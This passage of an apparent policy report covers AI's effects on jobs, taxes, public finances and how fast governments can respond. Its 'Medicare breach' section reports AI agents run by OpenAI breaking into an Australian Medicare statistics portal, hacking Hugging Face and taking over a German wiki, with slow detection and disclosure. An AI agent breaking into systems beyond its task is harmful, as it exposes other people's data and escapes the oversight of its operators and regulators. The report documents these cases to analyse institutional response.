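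The Danish study is a greater challenge to the idea that AI caused the decline. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but no strong link between the decline and whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI were the cause, one would expect the firms that use it to be the ones that stopped hiring.

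However, comparing firms can miss some effects. A firm might delay hiring because it expects AI to improve, even if it has not adopted any yet, or lose customers to a competitor that has. The study also dates from 2025, before the most capable AI agents appeared. In the United States, unlike in Denmark, young workers in the most exposed occupations fell furthest behind in the states that use Claude most, but those states differ from the rest in many other ways.

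### Britain and the call centres

British evidence is also ambiguous. The UK government cites an analysis by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that job adverts fell by 38% between 2022 and 2025 in occupations highly exposed to AI. They also fell by 21% in less exposed occupations, where AI could do little, so the decline there was more than half as large. A study at King's College London found that greater exposure was associated with fewer job postings from about seven months after ChatGPT's release, but postings returned to their original level after about 20 months, whereas a lasting replacement of workers by AI should have kept them lower.

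Employment of British computer programmers aged 16 to 24 fell by 44% in 2024, though this is one year's change in a small group. Over the following year, hospitality, which has little exposure to AI, accounted for 53% of British job losses. The government concludes that hiring is falling faster in occupations exposed to AI, but that it cannot yet say whether AI is the reason. Adoption was also still low in 2025, when about one in five British firms used AI or planned to, and fewer than a third of employees used it in firms that had adopted it.

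Call centres are a better place to look for displacement, because AI has been answering customers' questions for several years. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the eight most recent quarters, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009.

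The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing in the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, although entry-level opportunities are a concern. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* also describes overseas call centres as growing fast.

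These accounts can both be right. The Philippine figure covers information technology and other office services as well as call centres, and when companies move work from rich countries to cheaper ones, employment falls in one place and rises in the other. The worldwide decline is more relevant to AI, but at roughly 2% a year it is slow for one of the occupations most exposed to the technology.

### How much people use AI at work

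AI use at work has grown quickly, but most American employees still don't use it every day. Gallup found in August 2026 that 16% used it daily and 53% at least a few times a year. A year earlier, the figures were 10% and 45%, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported by *Fortune* in December 2026.

The hours people spend using AI are a better guide to its effect on jobs than the number of users. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports estimates from a national survey in May 2026. About 45% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, but it accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours, and the time it saved was equal to 2.2% of working hours. If employers had cut jobs in proportion to the time saved, they would have needed about 2% fewer workers. But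 workers can use that time to produce more, so the effect on jobs should be smaller.

The survey asks people about their own use of AI, so it misses systems that do a job with no employee involved, such as a chatbot that replaces a call-centre agent. It therefore measures assistance better than displacement. AI mostly helps frequent users with particular tasks. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that they spend less time searching for information and writing, while most report no change in collaboration or mental effort.

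### The Remote Labor Index

AI capability has changed much faster than any of these figures. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test whether AI agents could complete real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

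The score can rise sixteenfold without AI becoming sixteen times as capable, because each project is judged only as good enough or not. An agent that falls slightly short on hundreds of projects scores close to zero, and a modest improvement can then make many of them meet the standard at once. Meeting the standard still matters to clients, though, because an animation or a floor plan that is nearly good enough needs a professional to finish it.

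Timing partly explains the contrast with employment. The payroll data end in June 2026, five months before the 41.3% score, so they cannot show what employers will do with the newest systems. In March 2026, the best score was only about 4%.

The projects also differ from most jobs. The UK government warns that GDPval, which tests shorter professional tasks, covers precisely specified, self-contained digital work, while real work is often more ambiguous and involves more back-and-forth. The Remote Labor Index uses larger projects, but clients tend to give freelancers work that they can describe in a brief and separate from everything else, and a payroll clerk's week includes few projects of that kind. If an agent fails on nearly six in ten projects, someone also still has to check all of its work.

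Even a large rise in capability has a small effect while few employers use it. Suppose a tenth of all working hours goes to projects like these, and one employer in ten has reorganised its work so that AI can do them. The share of working hours that AI takes over is then:

- with a score of 2.5%: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.025%
- with a score of 41.3%: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.413 ≈ 0.4%

Either figure would be barely noticeable in national employment data. But if half of employers reorganised, the second figure would rise to about 2%, even if AI did not improve further.

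### What economists expect if progress is rapid

Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast the American economy under different rates of AI progress. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and the final sample included 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents took about eight hours on average to complete it.

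In the survey's "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It outperforms every freelance programmer, customer service agent, paralegal and clerical worker. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but the scenario leaves open how widely anyone uses it. Economists gave this future a 14% chance on average. These are their median forecasts:

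| | Expected overall | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61% | about 59% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 55% |

Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025 and would probably fall even without AI because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for roughly half of a projected fall to 55%, or about 10 million jobs. Economists expected unemployment of only about 6% even with rapid AI progress.

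Their forecast and the British Take-Off scenario both have growth close to that of the post-war decades, but unemployment passes recession levels only in Take-Off. The economists expected modest effects mainly because they thought adoption would be slow and uneven, as it was with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips. AI specialists expected somewhat more growth, with a median forecast of 5.3% by the late 2040s if progress is rapid.

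The medians don't show how uncertain the economists were. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the same survey, gives their 80% range for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress as 45.5% to 61%. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' individual forecasts, they found about a one-in-seven chance that participation would fall below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

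Most of the economists invited did not take part, and those who did were younger and more often European than those who did not. Adjusting for this changed the results little. The survey also closed before most of the rise in Remote Labor Index scores, so the 14% probability may be out of date. The conditional forecasts should be less affected, because the economists made them on the assumption that AI becomes extremely capable.

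Experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Better AI test scores alone are therefore unlikely to settle the argument about jobs.

### Gradual change or the start of a take-off?

One would expect a small effect on employment if AI is going to change the economy over decades, but also if a rapid change is still in its early stages. Suppose AI has displaced 0.25% of workers after one year. In a gradual change, the total might grow by 0.25 percentage points each year, while in a rapid one it might double each year.

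| Workers displaced after | Steady path | Doubling path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 2 years | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 years | 0.75% | 1% |
| 4 years | 1% | 2% |
| 6 years | 1.5% | 8% |

The two paths are identical for two years. In the third, they differ by a quarter of a percentage point, which ordinary fluctuations can easily hide. By the sixth year, one path has led to a crisis, while the other barely shows in the employment statistics.

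So far the payroll gap has grown without accelerating, which looks more like the steady path. It reached 15% in the 32 months to July 2025, or about 5.6 points a year, and then widened by 4 points in the next 11 months, or about 4.4 points a year. But this is weak evidence about the newest AI systems, which employers had not yet used when the data ended, and it is no evidence against a take-off in capability.

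The most telling change would be a fall in experienced workers' employment in exposed occupations relative to other occupations. People in their forties should stay fairly safe in exposed jobs if AI remains better at textbook knowledge than at judgement, but experience should stop protecting them if AI overtakes experts, as in the Take-Off scenario. A rise in dismissals would also be new, because employers have so far adjusted mainly by hiring less.

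The share of working hours spent using AI would show whether adoption was speeding up. An earlier estimate put it at 3.5% at most in August 2024, and it was 6.3% in May 2026. If it jumped to 20% within a year and the time saved rose to match, that would suggest the usual delays were disappearing. Output per worker should then rise unusually fast in the industries that were cutting staff. If firms instead redesigned junior jobs around AI and entry-level hiring recovered, that would point to gradual change.

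Governments may want to agree in advance which of these signs would prompt them to act, but the data arrive at different speeds. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks the ADP payrolls every month, while the American Community Survey data available to Brynjolfsson and colleagues in August 2026 ended in 2024. A sudden change would therefore appear first in the ADP data, which are less representative. A recession would make such a change harder to interpret, because firms tend to automate during downturns and young workers fare badly in them even without automation. Comparing occupations exposed to AI with others would help, provided that the recession did not hit office work hardest for reasons unrelated to AI.

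## Who would receive the income, and what would happen to taxes

A country's output can grow while most of its workers get poorer. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. Suppose output rises from 100 to 120 while the labour share falls from 60% to 40%. Workers' total income then falls by a fifth, from 60 to 48, while the owners' income rises from 40 to 72.

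A falling labour share doesn't always mean falling pay. In this example, workers' total income would hold steady if output grew by half (60 ÷ 40 = 1.5). Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, expect AI that can do almost all work to raise output dramatically, so workers' total earnings could rise or fall. The result also depends on how quickly the share falls. Output takes about 14 years to grow by half at 3% a year, and a little over four at 10%. If the labour share fell from 60% to 40% within two years, output would have to grow by about 22% a year to keep workers' total income steady.

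A fall on that scale would be new for Britain. The labour share has stayed at about 55% since the mid-1980s, even as computers and the internet spread, according to *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official fiscal forecaster. The OBR estimates that over ten years AI could replace the work of about 10% of the labour force and assist another 30%, but it considers the net effect on the labour share unclear. Even AI that only assists workers might not raise their share, because it also raises the return on capital.

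Some owners of capital would gain more than others. When a product is easy to copy, competition pushes its price down and customers get most of the benefit. The largest profits go to whoever controls something scarce. In the Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario, the scarce resources are computing power, energy and capital. Many workers own some capital through their pensions, but school-leavers who can't find a first job usually own none.

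### Would cheaper goods make up for lower pay?

The OBR notes that higher productivity from AI would also raise real incomes, because cheaper goods and services let people buy more with the same pay. Better public services would help people whatever they earn. In Transformation Economy, for example, many people get better health care even as unemployment rises.

However, economists normally adjust output for inflation, so a fall in workers' real income from 60 to 48 already reflects average prices. Workers would do better than that only if the prices of the things they buy fell faster than other prices.

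Suppose a household spends half its income on services that AI can provide and half on rent, energy and other things in limited supply. Its pay then falls by 20%. If AI cuts the price of the services by 40%, the household's usual purchases cost 20% less, and it can still afford them all. But if the things in limited supply also become 20% more expensive, perhaps because data centres compete for electricity, its usual purchases cost only 10% less, and it can afford only about 89% of them.

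Debts are a further problem, because a mortgage payment of £1,000 stays at £1,000 when prices and wages fall. Cheaper goods and services also do little for someone who has lost their whole wage, because they still have to pay rent even if legal advice costs almost nothing.

### Would lost wages hold back growth?

Two of the British scenarios differ in how job losses affect growth. In Transformation Economy, unemployment and falling wages reduce consumer spending enough to cancel almost all the growth expected from advanced AI. In Take-Off, AI displaces even more workers, but luxury spending and an investment boom keep growth high.

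The argument depends on how much of their income people spend. In the following example, which leaves out taxes for simplicity, workers spend 90% of their income and owners spend 40%.

| | Before | After | After, if a third of capital income goes abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Workers' spending | 54 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| Owners' spending | 16 | 28.8 | 19.2 |
| Total consumer spending | 70 | 72 | 62.4 |
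| Output left for other buyers | 30 | 48 | 57.6 |

The other buyers are firms that invest, the government and foreign customers. Consumer spending hardly rises even though the owners nearly double theirs, so these other buyers would have to buy 60% more than before for firms to sell everything they could make. If they went on buying only 30, output would fall to 75 in the simplest textbook model, because each cut in production would reduce incomes and spending further. That model leaves out lower interest rates and other responses that would soften the fall, but it shows why growth in Take-Off needs an investment boom, since luxury spending alone would be too small.

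There are good reasons to expect more investment in Take-Off than in Transformation Economy. More capable AI has more profitable uses, and an arms race gives governments a reason to spend. Take-Off also has few physical or regulatory obstacles, whereas in Transformation Economy high energy prices and planning rules hold back British data centres. But the Government Office for Science mentions these differences without using them to explain why demand holds up in only one of the scenarios.

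Its other explanations are weaker. Asset owners take most of the gains in both scenarios, so their luxury spending should support demand in both. Profits leave Britain in Transformation Economy because American companies supply the AI. In Take-Off, an American partnership controls the best systems even more tightly, yet the office doesn't mention profits going abroad. If profits did go abroad, much of the luxury spending and investment would probably take place in the United States.

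The difference is therefore plausible for the world economy but poorly argued for Britain. The office acknowledges that the link between automation and growth is uncertain, and says more modelling is under way. Meanwhile, a department that uses Take-Off to test its plans should also try a version with weak demand, in which Britain has the job losses without the growth.

### How tax revenue could fall while output rises

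Most governments tax wages more heavily than profits, so a shift of income from workers to owners reduces the average tax rate. If the government takes 30% of labour income and 15% of capital income, its revenue is

output × [labour share × 0.30 + (1 − labour share) × 0.15]

| | Before | After | After, if a third of capital income goes abroad untaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 120 | 120 |
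| Labour share | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Tax on labour | 18 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Tax on capital | 6 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 25.2 | 21.6 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 24% | 21% | 18% |

If all the capital income stays taxable, the government collects slightly more money than before, but from a much larger economy. If a third of it escapes tax, the government collects less than before, and output would have to reach 133 for revenue to return to 24.

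Spending would rise at the same time. Suppose the government spent 24 before and now spends another 3 to support displaced workers. Its deficit would be 1.8 if all the capital income were taxable, and 5.4, or 4.5% of output, if a third of that income went abroad.

The OBR has made a similar calculation for Britain. It supposes that wages and salaries, a narrower measure than the labour share, fall from 40% of GDP in 2030–31 to 20% in 2075–76. The average tax rate is 46% on wages and 27% on profits, so moving 20% of GDP from wages to profits costs 0.20 × (46% − 27%) = 3.8% of GDP. Total tax falls from about 38% of GDP to under 35%. By comparison, the OBR expects the move to electric vehicles and other low-carbon technology to cost 1.1% of GDP over the same period.

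This loss is serious, but economic growth could make up most of it. GDP would have to be about 11% higher than otherwise to raise the same revenue. The OBR's central estimate is that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. If that continued for 45 years, output would be about 9% higher. In a take-off, the labour share might fall in a few years instead of 45. Growth might be faster too, but a government would have much less time to change its taxes.

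The OBR also assumes that Britain could tax all the extra profits and that tax rates on wages and profits would stay the same. It identifies a separate risk that the gains could go offshore or to parts of the economy that are hard to tax.

### The limits of taxing wages and spending

A government could raise tax rates on the wages that remain, but this works less and less well as the labour share falls. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on labour could raise. If s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their take-home pay, the maximum revenue as a share of output is

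s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

The tax rate that raises this amount is 1 ÷ (1 + ε × s). With ε = 0.5, an illustrative value, the results are:

| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 40% | 83% | 33% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

These rates are upper limits, and no one recommends them. British public revenue is currently about 40% of GDP, so at a labour share of 40%, even a wage tax at the upper limit could not raise that much by itself. The formula leaves out tax evasion and emigration, so the real limits are probably lower.

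Taxes on spending, such as VAT, would hold up better at first because owners of capital pay them too. In the spending example, consumer spending rises from 70 to 72 while labour income falls by a fifth. But spending falls as a share of output, from 70% to 60%, because owners save more of their income than workers do. If a third of capital income goes abroad, the share falls to 52%.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's value and use a growing part of it themselves. For example, a company run by AI might spend all its earnings on chips, power stations and robots to grow. Its output would add to GDP, but a tax on human consumption would collect nothing from it, so for that stage they turn to taxing AI capital directly. Such an economy goes well beyond the British scenarios for 2030, and the paper gives no date for it.

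### The IMF's two scenarios

In December 2025, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) held a workshop with the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative at the University of Virginia. About 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts, divided into six groups, discussed what advanced AI would do to economies under existing policies, and then how governments might respond. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results.

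The groups used two scenarios that assume the same technology but differ in how quickly societies adopt it. In both, AI reaches the level of human experts within five years and is technically able to do most cognitive and physical work by the early 2030s. These dates come from the heads of leading AI companies and are much earlier than economists' median forecasts.

In "baseline diffusion", licensing rules, job protection, public opposition and infrastructure shortages slow adoption. Investors lose confidence in 2027 because AI earns less than they hoped, and companies that borrowed to build data centres get into financial trouble. In "runaway diffusion", AI agents help spread the technology, robots build more robots, and some firms have no employees at all. The word "baseline" could mislead, since even that scenario assumes technical progress that most economists would call extreme.

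Participants expected output to grow in both scenarios, and faster in the runaway one. They expected household spending to weaken as people lost jobs, and investment to rise with the return on capital. These same two effects are weighted differently in the British scenarios. Participants couldn't say whether prices would rise or fall.

Taxes on labour would bring in less even if the remaining workers earned more. Higher corporate taxes might replace only part of the loss, because companies can move capital and countries compete to attract it. Government spending would rise, especially in the runaway scenario. Benefits that depend on a person's employment record would protect fewer people.

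Barhoumi and colleagues report informed judgements rather than model results. Their note helps identify what could go wrong, but it gives no estimates of lost revenue or extra spending, so a finance ministry can't use it to decide how much money to set aside. The note is also not independent of Korinek and Lockwood's work on taxes. Korinek heads the Virginia initiative and helped organise the workshop, and the IMF official who guided the note commented on the tax paper. Korinek also holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, although the company had no input into that paper.

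### Countries that import AI

According to the IMF workshop's participants, the loss of tax revenue would be worst in countries that mainly use AI rather than produce it. How much such a country loses depends on what it pays for AI.

Suppose a British bank replaces a payroll clerk who earns £30,000 with an AI service from an American company. At illustrative tax rates of 30% on wages and 15% on profits, the government used to collect £9,000 from the clerk's wage. If the service costs £2,000, the bank's profit rises by £28,000 and the government collects £4,200 of that. If the service costs £20,000, the profit rises by only £10,000 and the government collects £1,500. If competition forces the bank to pass the whole saving on to its customers, its profit doesn't rise and the government collects no extra tax on it.

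The clerk loses her job in all three cases, but Britain as a whole keeps most of the benefit if AI is cheap. Competition between suppliers therefore matters a great deal to an importing country. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using some leading models has fallen by more than 99%.

This casts doubt on the claim in Transformation Economy that large profits would go abroad. Two American companies dominate the market in that scenario, but AI is affordable for most purposes and far cheaper than an employee, so much of the saving should go to British firms or their customers. The Government Office for Science could still be right, for example if American firms take over banking and professional services instead of just selling AI to British firms. It doesn't explain which it assumes.

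The two cases also appear differently in the statistics. A fee a British bank pays to an American AI company is an import, so it reduces British GDP. A dividend the bank pays to an American shareholder reduces national income but not GDP, because GDP counts what a country produces, whoever owns it. GDP growth could therefore look healthy while the income available to British residents and their government grew much more slowly.

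Poorer countries face additional risks. Many have developed by using cheap labour to make goods for export, and the workshop's participants thought robots could bring that production back to rich countries. Rich countries would also need fewer migrant workers. Investment could move from the countries that most need it to places with reliable electricity, clear rules and good data infrastructure.

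### Borrowing before the gains arrive

Governments might have to pay more to borrow before AI raises their revenue. If investors expect very fast growth, they want a higher return on their savings, so interest rates can rise years before output does. Barhoumi and colleagues warn that higher rates would be hardest on governments with large debts.

Let d be government debt as a share of GDP, r the interest rate and g the growth rate, both after inflation. If tax revenue just covers spending other than interest, d changes each year by approximately

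(r − g) × d

If debt equals 100% of GDP and the interest rate and growth rate are both 2%, the debt ratio is stable. If the interest rate rises to 4% while growth stays at 2%, the ratio rises by about two percentage points a year. It would fall again if growth later reached 5%. In practice, interest costs rise slowly because governments pay the old rate on existing bonds until those bonds mature. Barhoumi and colleagues also note that current interest rates give little sign that investors expect extremely rapid growth soon.

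AI companies are also borrowing heavily. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the financing of AI investment as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both an investment and a customer. Such links make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others.

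According to Bank of England figures in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the largest cloud computing companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The sector is borrowing more than the British government when chip makers and data-centre operators are included.

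The Bank of England thinks this demand for money may be pushing up interest rates worldwide. It attributes most of the recent rise in the British government's borrowing costs to other causes, mainly higher energy prices and resilient growth, and says the UK financial system has coped well so far. But government debt is rising in many countries, which leaves them less able to respond to a new shock.

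Lenders could lose money whether AI falls short of expectations or improves very quickly. If it falls short, AI companies may be unable to repay what they borrowed to build data centres. If it improves very quickly, new equipment could make those data centres obsolete before the loans are paid off, and people who lose their jobs could default on mortgages and credit cards. Banks would then need help just as the government was collecting less tax on wages and spending more on the unemployed.

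## Whether laws and public bodies could keep pace

A government that was losing tax revenue while unemployment rose would need new laws, budgets and services quickly. Public bodies have sometimes managed this within weeks, but it usually takes them years. Their speed depends largely on what they had in place beforehand.

### From noticing a change to enforcing a rule

A public response has six steps. Officials must notice a change and agree what it means. The government then has to decide what to do, fund it, carry it out and enforce it. Recent cases suggest how long each step can take:

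| Step | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian government website, and officials read about it | 12 weeks |
| Agree | Economists debate whether AI has reduced the hiring of young workers | Over a year so far |
| Decide | The EU's AI Act, from proposal to law in force | 39 months |
| Fund | UK departments wait for the next spending review | Up to 2 years |
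| Carry out | Public bodies buy a large IT system | Often 12–24 months |
| Enforce | Ireland's data protection regulator investigates and fines WhatsApp (2018–2021) | 33 months |

These cases come from different countries, and steps can overlap, so their total is only a rough guide. But a response this slow at every step would take more than eight years, even if the money were available at once. The median take-off in Davidson's model lasts about three years, so a law that took as long as the AI Act would come into force after such a take-off had ended.

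The figure for IT systems comes from the appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, which expects slow-moving institutions to limit the use of AI even if capabilities accelerate. If an agency takes 18 months to buy an AI system, the length of the tasks that the best systems can complete grows about sixfold over that time at METR's long-run rate. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 32-fold. The agency would need a contract that let it switch to newer models.

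Some rules don't have to change as fast as AI does. A law on redundancy pay, for example, works the same way whichever AI model replaced the worker. Rules go out of date when something they assume stops being true, and how soon that happens varies by field. In cybersecurity it can happen within months, according to a warning from the Five Eyes countries' agencies reported in iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks*. Employment law may stay current for longer, because employers take time to reorganise around AI.

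### The AI Act's moving deadline

The EU's AI Act regulates AI mainly according to what people use it for. Its "high-risk" duties cover systems that, for example, sort job applications or assess loan applicants. Companies that supply these systems must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. Negotiators later had to add rules for general-purpose AI models. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027.

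In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, mainly because the technical standards setting out how companies could comply were not ready. The resulting amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

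The earliest of these high-risk duties will therefore apply 79 months after the Commission proposed them. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024. Over the next 23 months, the length of the software tasks that the best AI could complete grew about 180-fold, and none of the high-risk duties had taken effect by the end of that period.

Passing the law took 39 of the 79 months, and preparing to apply it will take the other 40. Even if the EU had legislated twice as fast, companies would still have needed standards, and each member state would still have needed a regulator.

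Amending the Act took only about eight months, although the Centre for Future Generations, in *The closing window for AI governance*, had expected it to be difficult. The amendment also banned apps that use AI to make fake nude images of people. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that this ban had begun to apply, just over four months after the amendment came into force. A ban is quicker to introduce than the high-risk duties because a company can comply by withdrawing its product, without waiting for a technical standard.

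The delay may also improve the rules, because standards written in 2027 can take account of newer systems. The Centre for Future Generations warned that acting too early could commit institutions to an approach that doesn't suit the way AI develops. During the delay, someone an AI system wrongly rejects for a job has to rely on older laws on discrimination and data protection.

### The Medicare breach

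On 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public files. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had earlier failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

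| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it internally | Up to 54 |
| From OpenAI's record to its email to the Australian government | At least 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 |
| From then until the government announced new AI safety laws | 52 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It then emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at its address for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. They began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. In May, the Australian government had warned its agencies that AI was shortening attacks from days to hours, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

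Even so, the government caused only a tenth of the delay before the prime minister's office found out, and the other 83 days passed before OpenAI sent its email. A legal duty to report such incidents within three days would have saved about four weeks, but it could not have made OpenAI notice the breach sooner. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the planned laws would require rapid notification. Parliament is due to consider them in 2027.

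Other incidents suggest that slow discovery and disclosure are common. OpenAI took a week to notice that another of its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews's *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed a third incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters revealed it. A government that relies on companies to report problems will learn of them late if the companies haven't noticed them or prefer to keep them quiet.

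The Medicare breach did little damage. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delays would have mattered far more if an agent had been changing records or switching off a power grid.

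Political attention also fades after a crisis. After two large data breaches in 2022, Services Australia wrote plans for incidents in which other organisations leak people's Medicare numbers. In those plans, the agency noted that it had no legal power to make the organisations share information. Three years later, the federal auditor was still recommending that the government create such a power, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

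### Paying millions of wages within weeks

On 20 March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, the British government announced that it would pay 80% of wages, up to £2,500 a month, for employees whose employers kept them on without work. Employers could claim from 20 April and received the money within about six working days. The scheme eventually supported more than 11 million jobs and cost about £70 billion.

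The scheme for employees was quick mainly because the tax authority already received details of almost every employee's pay each time an employer ran its payroll. A similar scheme for self-employed people took 48 days from announcement to first claims, compared with 31 for employees. The authority had only annual tax returns for the self-employed and had to calculate their average profits. In the United States, Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because many states' computer systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's wage.

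Politics also helped, because the cause of the job losses was obvious, employers and unions both wanted the scheme, and Parliament passed emergency legislation within days. Ministers also accepted that a fast scheme would involve mistakes. People who had just changed jobs missed out at first, and error and fraud cost about £3.5 billion, or 5% of the total.

Within weeks of a decision, the same payroll system could send money to people who had lost their jobs to AI. But the pandemic scheme paid employers to keep jobs that everyone expected to return, whereas a payroll clerk's job might be gone for good. Agreeing that an emergency had begun and deciding to pay would also take longer, possibly years. A virus that fills hospitals is hard to dispute, but a rapid loss of jobs to AI could look the same as a gradual one for the first two years.

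### Schools, courts and officials

England's government began a review of the school curriculum in July 2024, and schools are due to start teaching the new version in September 2028. An 11-year-old who starts secondary school that month will turn 18 in 2035. In the Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario, AI overtakes human experts in 2029, before she starts her third year.

Much of what schools teach, such as reading, arithmetic and working with other people, should stay useful. Training for particular jobs is more likely to become outdated. If a college needs a year to design a course and students take two years to complete it, the college has to predict what employers will want three years ahead. Shorter courses would reduce the risk, and AI tutors might help people learn faster, but neither would help much if the jobs disappeared during the training.

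Courts and regulators have a different problem, because AI makes it easy to produce documents that they then have to read. Suppose a tribunal can decide 100 cases a week, and AI helps more people apply, raising the number of new cases from 95 a week to 120. The backlog then grows by 20 cases a week. After a year, 1,040 cases are waiting, and a new applicant waits more than ten weeks. Many of the extra claims may be justified, since people who could never afford a lawyer would now have help. A take-off would add more claims, because more people would dispute dismissals and benefit decisions.

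Some documents also contain mistakes that take time to find. In 2025 the High Court in London considered a claim for £89 million in which 18 of the 45 court rulings cited did not exist. People can also deliberately flood regulators that ask for public comments. In 2017 the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Many of the fakes repeated the same wording, which made them easier to spot, but today's AI could write each one differently.

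Officials could use AI to deal with the extra work, but they would still have to decide whether to trust its recommendations. An official who reviews 40 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, but only 72 seconds if she reviews 400. If only one in 200 is wrong, it is also hard to stay alert.

Even simple automated decisions can go unchecked. Between 2015 and 2019, the agency now called Services Australia wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people because a system known as Robodebt spread their annual income evenly across the year. The government took about four years to stop using this method, even though any official could have checked the arithmetic.

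Checking a random sample thoroughly would work better than glancing at every case. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. But the checkers still have to recognise the error, which is difficult if the AI's recommendation relies on knowledge they lack.

### A century of decisions in ten years

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. It illustrates this by imagining everything from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People don't think any faster, so it is as if they lived through the real century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

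Laws and procedures can also have fixed timetables. In 2020 the US medicines regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may have been because the regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

Their estimate uses the growth model for AI research, applied to technology as a whole, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves in the long run by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year. For progress to be ten times faster, research effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold and then grow by 40% a year. Over a decade, the total increase would be

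21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620.

In their cautious scenario, AI increases research effort about ten-million-fold over the decade, far more than necessary.

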